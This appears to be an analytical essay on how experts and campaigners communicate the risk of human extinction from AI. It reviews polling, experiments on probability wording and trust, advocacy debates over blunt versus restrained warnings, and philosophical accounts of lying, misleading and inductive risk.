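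The study had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from answering the same question twice, or from a wish to please the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. Making the survey anonymous reduced the pressure to please but can't have removed it. The study also had no second audience that heard an equally able sceptic. If newcomers in that audience had moved just as far in the other direction, it would suggest that newcomers follow whoever addresses them. The second survey took place the same evening, so nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted a week.

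Field's reading experiment barely changed experts' opinions. A comparison group read a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk, and the other participants each read a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. But with 111 people split among four texts, Field could have detected only a large effect.

### What people hear in "unlikely"

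In their survey, Kestin and Soares printed "very unlikely or impossible" beside probabilities below 5%, "unlikely" beside 5–20% and "possible but unlikely" beside 20–40%. On that scale, Hubinger could have described his estimate of more than 10% as "unlikely", and few readers would have guessed that he was alarmed. In reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, "unlikely" instead means a probability below 33%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%.

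In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities they thought the phrases were meant to convey. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the IPCC's definition, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. The pattern held across 17 languages. In an earlier experiment, readers misjudged the phrases even when they could consult the IPCC's definitions. Readers did better when the numerical range appeared next to the words in the sentence.

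These results complicate the charge that the 2009 panel's phrase "low likelihood" reassured the public too much. If a panelist meant one chance in a thousand, a reader might well have imagined one in ten and overestimated how worried the experts were. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also attach higher probabilities to the same phrase when the outcome is more severe. Extinction is as severe as outcomes get, although neither team tested statements about AI.

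A phrase can also affect people's decisions without changing their estimate of the probability. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a medical treatment as having "some possibility" of helping or as being "quite uncertain" to help. People attached similar probabilities to the two phrases, but were much more willing to recommend the treatment with "some possibility". That phrase makes people think about success, while "quite uncertain" makes them think about failure. By the same reasoning, "a low likelihood of extinction" may make people think of survival, while "some chance of extinction" makes them think of death. A listener could attach the same probability to both phrases but want the government to act only after hearing the second.

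### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration, and one of the experiments used an article on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, if at all. Saying only that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

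Disagreement among experts seems to make people doubt the science more than a margin of error does. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, also in 2020, reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that news of experts contradicting one another was the most likely to have bad effects such as this doubt. Estimates of existential risk from AI involve this kind of uncertainty. A range from 0.1% to 50% comes from people who disagree about how the world works, not from error in a measurement. Readers who learn of it may well trust AI experts less. But if the experts don't know the answer, readers are right to put less trust in any single figure, and a summary that keeps their trust by hiding the disagreement misleads them.

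Warnings can also reduce trust in the thing they describe. *Beyond “AI Can Make Mistakes”* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people on health advice from chatbots. Those who saw structured warnings about the risks trusted chatbots less than those who didn't, by a little under half a standard deviation, but felt no better able to decide when to rely on them. The experiment didn't measure trust in the warning's writer, so it doesn't show how frankness would affect AI researchers' reputations.

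Trust in the speaker matters for warnings of catastrophe too. In September 2026, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the research firm Engagious tested a message that cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

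### Did public opinion move in September 2026?

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and extinction many times. The table below combines polls by YouGov and Quinnipiac with three that other outlets described: a YouGov poll in MarketingProfs, a Yahoo News poll in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) and a Politico poll in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

| Date | Pollster | What it asked | Result |
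|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Oct 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Early 2026 | YouGov | How concerned are you that "a technology" will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| 13–15 Sept 2026 | Public First for Politico | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
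| Late Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

No two of these polls asked the same question, so the change from 36% to 73% in less than two years does not show that fear of extinction doubled. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to worry about than AI ending the human race. Public First offered "moderate risk" as an answer, and the 26% who chose it may have had anything from 1% to 50% in mind. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because people can be concerned about an outcome they think improbable if it would be terrible enough.

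Asking people to choose among dangers gives far lower figures. In a YouGov survey of several Western countries, 9% to 16% of people in each country put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Wording also affects support for policies. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about a pause in AI research in more neutral terms than YouGov had used. It found 51% support, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls.

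Polls that asked the same question before and after September's warnings show no clear change in opinion. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share saying yes rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest figure so far, but with 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. The warnings had reached people, since 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

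Neither question mentions extinction, though, so people could have become more afraid of it without changing these answers. YouGov has asked about extinction repeatedly. In 2023, when it asked about nine possible causes, AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Concern about AI ending humanity had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. It then rose, but only on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals who were concerned grew from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov may have taken the latest reading before Coxon resigned, so the increase can't be attributed to his warning.

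Some worries about AI were growing well before September. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated a question about AI and jobs, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. A pollster who found more pessimism in late September would need to separate the effect of the warnings from this trend, and from anger about data centres and the Hugging Face hack.

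YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week after the warnings. Almost one Briton in four told the pollster Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. People are often wrong about why they changed a habit, or even whether they did, so records of chatbot use would be better evidence. By late October Britons' concerns centred on privacy and trust, and half still used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

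An earlier burst of alarming coverage had little visible effect. During the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 18% of Britons said AI first made them think of risks to humanity's survival, and 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Both figures were essentially unchanged from a previous poll, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

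In the American polls of September 2026, as in Hoes and Gilardi's work, people worried more about nearer and more familiar dangers. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same order from a survey of 2,051 adults. Most feared that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger share feared that people would use it to harm others.

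People who fear AI more also tend to support regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 American survey that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to favour slowing or banning its development. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show that making people more afraid would make them want more regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on different themes and found that existential risk mobilised people least.

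### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have compared a reassuring or softened expert message about AI with a candid one, so the claim that downplaying existential risk misleads people has not been tested directly. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI's benefits come closest to reassurance, but praising what AI can do is different from telling people that scientists think a catastrophe is unlikely. Field and the Harvard team presented the case for worry, and neither had a group that heard an expert play down the risk.

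Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could check whether readers understood what experts think, though not whether readers' own estimates were right, since nobody knows the true probability of extinction. They would first ask a panel of experts to estimate the risk. Some participants would then read a summary modelled on the 2009 report, including its phrases "low likelihood" and "overall comfort". Others would read the full spread of estimates, a warning from the most worried expert, or nothing about AI. All participants would guess how many of the experts had put the risk at 10% or more, give their own estimate, and answer both questions again a month later.

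The summary would have misled its readers if they underestimated how many experts were worried and readers of the full spread did not. If readers of the warning overestimated the number, that would support the critics of alarm. Budescu's findings make the result hard to predict, since readers might take "low likelihood" to mean a larger risk than most of the experts had in mind.

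## The case for blunt warnings and the case for restraint

People who think AI could end humanity can't wait for an experiment on how listeners react before deciding how to talk about the danger. Some of them want experts to say outright that AI may kill everyone. Others advise more caution, particularly with officials, and some campaigners would rather talk about jobs and children. All of them are predicting how listeners will react, mostly from their own experience.

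### Soares's argument for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people who fear AI often undermine themselves by sounding ashamed of the fear. He thinks listeners notice the embarrassment and conclude that the belief is shameful, but are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. He uses "courage" to mean plainly naming what you think is the real problem. This doesn't require rudeness, and he is happy for a speaker to tell a senator that the senator doesn't have to agree.

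One of Soares's examples is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. "My worries are much bigger than that," the official replied, and described a superintelligence wiping people out, in a process that could start within three years.

He also cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so publicly. He also had an interest in promoting the book, which he asked his readers to pre-order. The endorsements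 show that some influential people will publicly endorse a very blunt warning, but not that a milder book would have done worse, since nobody asked the same people to endorse one.

A dispute over California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from a single case. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. A friend who helped write the bill took the veto as proof that he was wrong, since an even milder version might have passed. Soares instead noticed that Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and concluded that politicians had not understood the bill's purpose. He asked why its drafters were requesting annual reports if they believed that everyone might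 die.

He concedes that the veto isn't evidence for either interpretation. One critic in the comments asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. The veto doesn't show whether he was right about the debate.

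Soares particularly dislikes the argument that even a very small chance of disaster from AI deserves attention because the consequences would be so great. He thinks this argument does "a bunch of damage", since hardly anyone who has studied the matter thinks the chance is very small. A commenter suggested that the damage may happen because people constantly hear such arguments about improbable disasters and learn to ignore them all. The commenter had seen many readers online dismiss concern about AI for this reason.

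Soares's claim about what informed people believe is too strong. Another commenter cited Quintin Pope, a well-known critic of the arguments for AI doom, and recalled his estimate as about 1%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project studied the question at length and still gave a median of 0.12%. Someone who believes the risk is 1% can honestly say that even a small chance matters. Soares's objection is much stronger against the people he mainly had in mind, who privately consider the danger substantial but call it small to sound reasonable. They lead listeners to underestimate how worried they are, and this may not even get people to listen to them.

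Other critics questioned how much confidence matters. Soares had suggested that advocates who spend their time arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% end up sounding unsure in front of officials, even though they all think the race to superintelligence is reckless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was "pretty skeptical that this is a big effect". He agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but warned against treating a contested belief as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and may not feel free to object.

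Another criticism was that the dinner showed which beliefs officials will listen to, not how speakers should express them. It shows even less about persuasion, because the official was already worried about extinction and raised it unprompted. The other guests had misjudged their audience. A critic also thought that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, which was part of why he proposed writing the book.

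Researchers could test his claim by having one speaker present the same warning either confidently or apologetically to randomly chosen listeners. They could also vary the warning's content, from bioweapons to extinction, to separate its effect from that of the delivery. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk.

### An earlier and harsher version

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) described reasoning they had heard from many people in AI safety, who thought that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence would be best but wouldn't happen. These people believed that asking for a stop would make officials take them less seriously on measures the officials might accept, and concluded that they should ask only for those measures. Leahy and Alfour called this approach lying, and said that people who took it to gain influence were lying "for personal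 gain".

Leahy and Alfour argued that if worried people across a community loudly endorse moderate policies and say only in private that they would rather stop, anyone who asks for a stop in public looks like an eccentric. They said they had often been told they were in a minority. They blamed "responsible scaling policies", under which an AI company promises to add safeguards or pause if its models become too dangerous. ARC, Christiano's research organisation, had described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour wanted leading organisations and company staff to declare together that progress should stop. Nobody would then have to speak alone, which is much the same problem as in the example of the ten researchers who wait for one another.

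To prove the accusation, the accusers would have needed to know what the silent people believed, but they quoted nobody. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence", yet at about that time a campaign truck was circling London's Parliament Square with a video of him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, so he had plainly not hidden his fear. He hadn't called for an immediate halt, but he may not have wanted one. One commenter argued that many of the accused thought other policies could bring the risk below 10%, and that well-enforced scaling policies might reduce it to less than 5%. People who believed this were giving their real opinion when they recommended those policies. Another commenter took up the challenge and wrote that they would press a button to stop progress for 50 years, but didn't think it very important for everyone to say so.

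The response to Coxon's posts in September 2026 supports the causal claim better than anything in the essay, because frankness spread much as Leahy and Alfour would have predicted. But fear had also grown during the year, so we can't tell from the outcome how much the frankness contributed.

### The case for restraint

Eli Tyre wished people wouldn't hold back, but his long reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* gives the fullest account of why they do. He drew on conversations with people in AI policy, whom he had met while evaluating grants. Many of them warned officials that criminals could use AI to develop bioweapons. They believed this, but they were more concerned about AI taking over and left that out because they expected to lose credibility. Tyre had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who spoke openly about takeover and lost standing as a result.

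He also described how careless advocates could harm the others. Some enthusiastic newcomers might meet congressional staff and propose, for example, that the government license AI developers. They don't know which proposals are politically possible or who is allied with whom. The staff listen politely and laugh about it afterwards. When an experienced organisation makes a similar proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with people they consider foolish. Tyre thought this effect was real because officials have little time to judge ideas on their merits and rely on who else supports them.

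If Tyre is right, a blunt warning can harm other advocates more than the speaker. Confirming this would require comparing how officials responded to similar proposals depending on what they had heard before and from whom. Tyre offered no such comparison, and Soares's meetings went well. Their accounts are compatible, though. The members of Congress who praised the book in private but wouldn't endorse it found the argument credible and still thought it politically damaging to say so.

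Restraint can also keep a coalition together. People who fear bioweapons, job losses or extinction may all support the same safety tests, and an advocate who insists on extinction may drive some of them away. Soares thinks that avoiding the subject can also lose support, because people who share the main fear may oppose a bill that seems to be about something minor. Neither side in this exchange counted the allies gained or lost.

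Plain speech about a danger can also turn into condemnation of people. In the comments on Soares's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller urged readers to call those who build advanced AI evil, and another commenter discussed whether the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann had been evil. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that Nazi comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people making them, and that radicals often hurt their own causes. He mentioned a controversy over protest during the civil rights movement, but the research behind it compared violent protests with non-violent ones, so it is weak evidence about frank language. Soares thought that asking whether AI workers were evil distracted from his argument.

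Some people sound hesitant because they are unsure what should be done. One commenter, who thought the risk was lower than Soares did, said they couldn't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying how. The commenter pointed to left-wing opponents of the Shah of Iran, who confidently demanded an end to his regime and didn't want the one that replaced it. A commenter replying to Leahy and Alfour made a similar distinction about climate change, saying that scientists helped by confirming the danger was real, but that pressuring them to endorse shrinking the economy was harmful. An expert who is blunt about the risk but doesn't commit to a remedy is therefore not necessarily concealing anything.

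A speaker who sounds certain also has more to lose from being wrong. In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in a legal case. Confident witnesses seemed more credible than hesitant ones, but they lost more credibility when they made a mistake. If the same is true of warnings about AI, Soares's advice would work until a prediction failed.

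Even an accurate estimate of extinction risk can look like a failed prediction. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade is a little over 10%, there is still almost a 90% chance that humanity will survive to 2036. Survival should barely reduce his credibility. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 10% or 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should still give the higher figure a 47% chance of being correct, down from 50%. But someone who remembers only "AI could kill us all" will probably count it as a false alarm. Speakers can make this mistake less likely by stating the probability and the period, which doesn't make a warning any less blunt.

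Tyre was unsure whether a discredited forecaster would recover if events proved her right. He wanted people in AI policy to be much more open, but he didn't want to punish them for holding back, because they knew officials far better than he did. He added that a warning would sound less strange if 50 people from well-known institutions said together that the risk was above 10%. People in AI policy may have kept the subject from gaining acceptance by each trying to sound respectable.

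### Talking about jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues advised campaigners in November 2025 to begin with harms that people already recognise. They argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they can't. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with something they can't relate to their own lives, such as an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

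Studies of other subjects support each of these tendencies, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of them for AI. Their results fit the explanation about death poorly and the one about personal experience better. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. Public interest also surged when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, so people will evidently engage with death if they can picture it.

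The team tested its advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

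This method measures which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Nobody had to sign a petition, so a message's popularity doesn't show how many people it would persuade to sign one. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the theme's score, as happened with mental health. The focus groups raised a further doubt about the winning theme, because people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also covered members of the public, so advocates can't use it to decide what to say to the officials whom Soares and Tyre were discussing.

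A former organiser at the campaign group PauseAI came to the opposite conclusion from experience. The organiser had expected people who joined over other issues to care about extinction risk later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the people running Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material. "We literally got zero uptake," the former organiser wrote in the comments on Soares's post, replying to someone who had suggested starting with job losses and deepfakes. Publicity about copyright also attracted little attention. This is one person's account, and PauseAI did not make a matching appeal about extinction to the same artists, but it concerns whether people joined, which the message test didn't measure.

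The strategy also works only if laws about familiar harms help protect people from catastrophe. A campaign about chatbots and suicide might lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could help to control far more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, though they offer the comparison as a guide rather than a prediction. They also warn that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control. To confirm the claim, researchers would have to check whether the laws that result from such campaigns cover the most powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues report no case of this happening with AI.

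A finding that the right messages can mobilise people makes the work of three of the team's four members more valuable. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and another works for Blue State, a campaign agency. The team also took part in the movement whose methods they criticise, so they are less likely to have dismissed warnings of extinction out of hostility.

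### Whether a message works and whether it is honest

Alfour's *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to his essay with Leahy, says that public lying is a common strategy, "and it works, but it should be faulted". The original essay called concealment "a terrible strategy". Both claims can be true if hiding a belief brings one adviser influence but makes it harder for everyone else to express that belief. In that case, the success of individual advisers isn't evidence that the community should copy them.

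Bluntness can mislead too. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. Many of those authorities see a serious danger, but that is a much weaker claim than the title of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. LeCun rejects warnings of near-term extinction altogether. A listener could wrongly conclude from the question that the leading experts expect everyone to die. Soares tells people not to pretend that something is obvious to them when it isn't, but a sincere speaker can still give listeners this false impression.

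Choosing to talk about present harms is not dishonest in itself. Stuart Russell considers human misuse the greater risk in the short run, so he would be giving his real opinion if he spoke mainly about misuse for now. Soares's example of cowardice is someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but says only that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. Someone whose main fear was bioweapons could say the same thing candidly.

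Trippenbach and colleagues tell fellow members of the AI safety community that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but they recommend that campaigners begin with jobs and children. They may sincerely care about both, and they published their reasoning openly. But a parent who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots probably hasn't read it, and may not realise that the organisers' main aim is to prevent human extinction.

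Campaigners can use a present harm to attract attention and still give their main reason. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for allegedly breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul, the signs and speeches presented extinction as a major reason to care. Researchers could repeat the message test with half of the messages about jobs and children including a sentence that says the organisers' greatest fear is extinction. If those messages did equally well, campaigners would have no practical reason to leave the sentence out. If they did much worse, the difference would show how much of the messages' appeal depended on concealing the organisers' main concern.

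## When a true statement about AI risk misleads

A campaigner who talks about children but leaves out extinction may say nothing false. The same is true of a scientist who calls extinction unlikely without mentioning that her colleagues disagree. Philosophers of language have explained how true sentences can give listeners false beliefs, and philosophers of science have asked how careful experts must be when a mistake could kill people.

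### What listeners infer

Suppose a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a petrol station round the corner. He will assume it is open, although she hasn't said so, because her remark would otherwise be no use to him. The philosopher Paul Grice, who came up with this example, called such an unstated suggestion an implicature. He argued that listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as they need. If the passer-by knows that the station has closed for the night, she has misled the driver even though what she said is true.

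Listeners also draw conclusions from weak words. If someone says she keeps some of her money in cash, most people will think she doesn't keep all of it in cash, because she could just as easily have said "all". Similarly, an expert who says extinction "can't be ruled out" suggests that she has no stronger view. If she privately puts the chance at one in five, her listeners will greatly underestimate how likely she thinks it is.

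Because listeners expect statements to be relevant, they can also make the opposite error and overestimate the risk. People rarely mention dangers they consider negligible, so "AI could kill us all" suggests a chance large enough to act on, even though "could" is true of a one-in-a-million chance.

A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. The passer-by could say that the station may be shut, and the expert could add "and I'd put it at one in five". Listeners also infer less from someone they distrust. A viewer who thinks a chief executive is protecting his company's share price won't read much into his calm, so the interview may mislead only viewers who trust him.

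### Lying, misleading and carelessness

On the philosopher Jennifer Saul's account, a person lies if she says something she believes to be false in a setting where she vouches for its truth, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* explains. An executive who thought AI was dangerous but told a journalist it was safe would therefore be lying even if AI turned out to be safe. Saul contrasts lying with President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", which was true if the relationship had ended by then but suggested that there had never been one.

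*Just go ahead and lie* (Saul, 2012) argues, against a common view, that misleading is no less bad than lying, apart from a few special contexts. In one of Saul's cases, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows he has since been killed and wants to spare the mother. The doctor has the same motive and produces the same false belief whether she lies ("He's fine") or misleads ("I saw him yesterday and he was fine").

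Lying is usually considered worse than misleading. Jonathan Adler, drawing on Kant, defends this view by arguing that listeners share responsibility for the conclusions they draw. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty because his victim wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. Her reviewer finds the comparison unsettling, because a misled listener has to form the false belief herself, whereas a mugging victim needn't do anything. Webber (2023) also thinks we should generally treat lying as worse, but describes Clea Rees's argument that misleading is worse. Listeners have to trust both what a speaker says and what she implies, and Rees holds that a misleader exploits both kinds of trust while a liar exploits only one.

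Adler's argument is weakest when experts talk to the public about AI, because a reader who can't check a claim about machine intelligence has to rely on how the expert puts it. But the usual view that lying is worse than misleading has a practical point in its favour, since a journalist can at least build on the literal words of someone who misleads but never lies.

*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul 2021), a talk about statistics, adds cases in which nobody intends to deceive. Saul's example is Fred, a public health official who announces during a shortage of COVID-19 tests that confirmed cases are falling. His statement is true, but he hasn't considered that people unaware of the shortage will think the disease is receding. Saul calls this negligent misleading. If Fred carefully explains the shortage but someone cuts the explanation before the interview goes viral, the fault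 lies with whoever misused his words. If he announces a fall without checking and cases haven't fallen, that is a negligent falsehood. Saul expects more care from officials, journalists and doctors than from a bartender chatting with a friend.

She also thinks that experts sometimes have to step in when others misuse their work. Benford's law describes how often each digit appears in certain sets of numbers. In 2006 Walter Mebane, an expert on election statistics, wrote that a test based on the law was worth taking seriously as a sign of fraud. After the 2020 American election, conspiracy theorists applied a version of the law to the first digits of local vote counts, where it doesn't work. Mebane had said nothing misleading, but within days of the election he published a paper explaining the mistake.

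### How sure an expert needs to be

An expert also has to decide how much evidence she needs before she calls something safe or dangerous. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that science alone can't settle this. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand far more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of an ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

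Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. An expert on AI can err by reassuring people about a real danger or by raising a false alarm. Suppose she thinks a false reassurance would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. To minimize expected harm, she should warn people whenever she puts the chance of catastrophe above 1%. If a false reassurance were only nine times as bad, perhaps because a needless halt would delay new medicines, she should warn them above 10%. (The threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms.) Two honest experts who both put the chance at 5% could therefore disagree about whether to warn people.

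Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's starting point, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thought their job is to assign probabilities, which other people can use to make decisions. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. That seems right, but Jeffrey's approach still leaves more of the decision to the public. If an expert says "5%" rather than "safe" or "dangerous", listeners can apply their own threshold for danger instead of the expert's.

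In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Heather Douglas applies Rudner's argument to experts who advise the public. She argues that they have a responsibility to consider the consequences of error whenever they make empirical claims. One of her examples is toxicologists testing whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in animals. A strict statistical standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, so the industry avoids needless regulation while the public faces more danger. Douglas thinks the toxicologists should weigh these harms when they set the standard.

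In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that scientists can set standards of evidence without consulting social values. They think consulting those values would make science less trustworthy, because it encourages wishful thinking and because people disagree about values in ways that further evidence can't resolve. They would keep the question of whether a claim is well supported separate from whether to act on it.

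If a researcher who dislikes AI companies calls a model "dangerous", readers can't tell how much her choice of word reflects the evidence and how much it reflects her dislike. She can avoid this problem by stating her estimate of the risk separately from her judgment of it, for example by saying that she puts the chance of disaster at 2% and considers that too high.

Inductive risk doesn't justify reporting a higher probability than one believes. If an expert believes the probability is 2% but reports 10% to be safe, and a minister then adds his own margin of safety, the estimate has been adjusted for caution twice.

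### Being effective and being honest

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". Scientists have to tell the whole truth, with all its caveats, but as human beings they also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support, which requires media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He said each scientist has to find a balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

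Schneider's critics often left out the last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon withdrew those words but, according to Schneider (1996), the quotation Simon then called correct still misrepresented the interview, because it took Schneider's real words out of context.

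Schneider maintained that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for caveats or the full range of threats. The critics had some excuse, because "we have to" can easily sound like advice. But the rest of his record supports his explanation. He recommended metaphors that convey urgency and uncertainty, and he wanted scientists to back up their soundbites with articles and books that gave the curious the details. He also urged them to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

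Shortly before he died in 2010, he followed this advice in a televised debate with sceptics. He told them it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst ones. Then he gave his own position, "I don't take 10% risks with planetary life support system," and immediately added that this was a personal value. He also complained that reporters turned his concern about serious scenarios into a belief that the worst was certain, and treated colleagues who gave the same scenarios a smaller probability as if they had ruled them out.

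Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticised her field's consensus, reprints this exchange in *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication* (2011). She argues that the bind affects only scientists who try to influence policy, not those who simply explain their latest findings to a reporter. This distinction helps less with AI, because a researcher who gives her honest estimate of the chance of extinction will influence policy whether she wants to or not.

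### Four questions

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any public statement on AI risk:

1. What does the speaker believe?
2. What will this audience infer?
3. Would the audience want the omitted fact for its decision?
4. Was a short, clearer statement available?

A statement misleads if the audience will predictably infer something false from it, would want to know the missing fact, and could have been told it in one sentence. If the speaker knew the impression was false, she misled people deliberately. If she should have noticed the problem but didn't, she was negligent. If she took proper care and still held the false belief herself, she made an honest mistake.

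The first question is often unanswerable. Outsiders can compare what someone tells different audiences, but they can't directly check what that person believes, and many people worry about the risk without estimating its probability. In such cases, outsiders can say only that the statement was misleading if the speaker held a particular belief.

Members of a group may disagree, and its spokesperson may not share the majority's view. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. This is plausible for someone reporting an established finding, because the public needs the finding, not her feelings about it. But there are few established findings about extinction from AI, so the public has to rely mainly on experts' sincere judgement. In *The trust-based communicative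 obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall rejects John's position altogether, arguing that it would let experts lie or withhold information to keep the public's trust.

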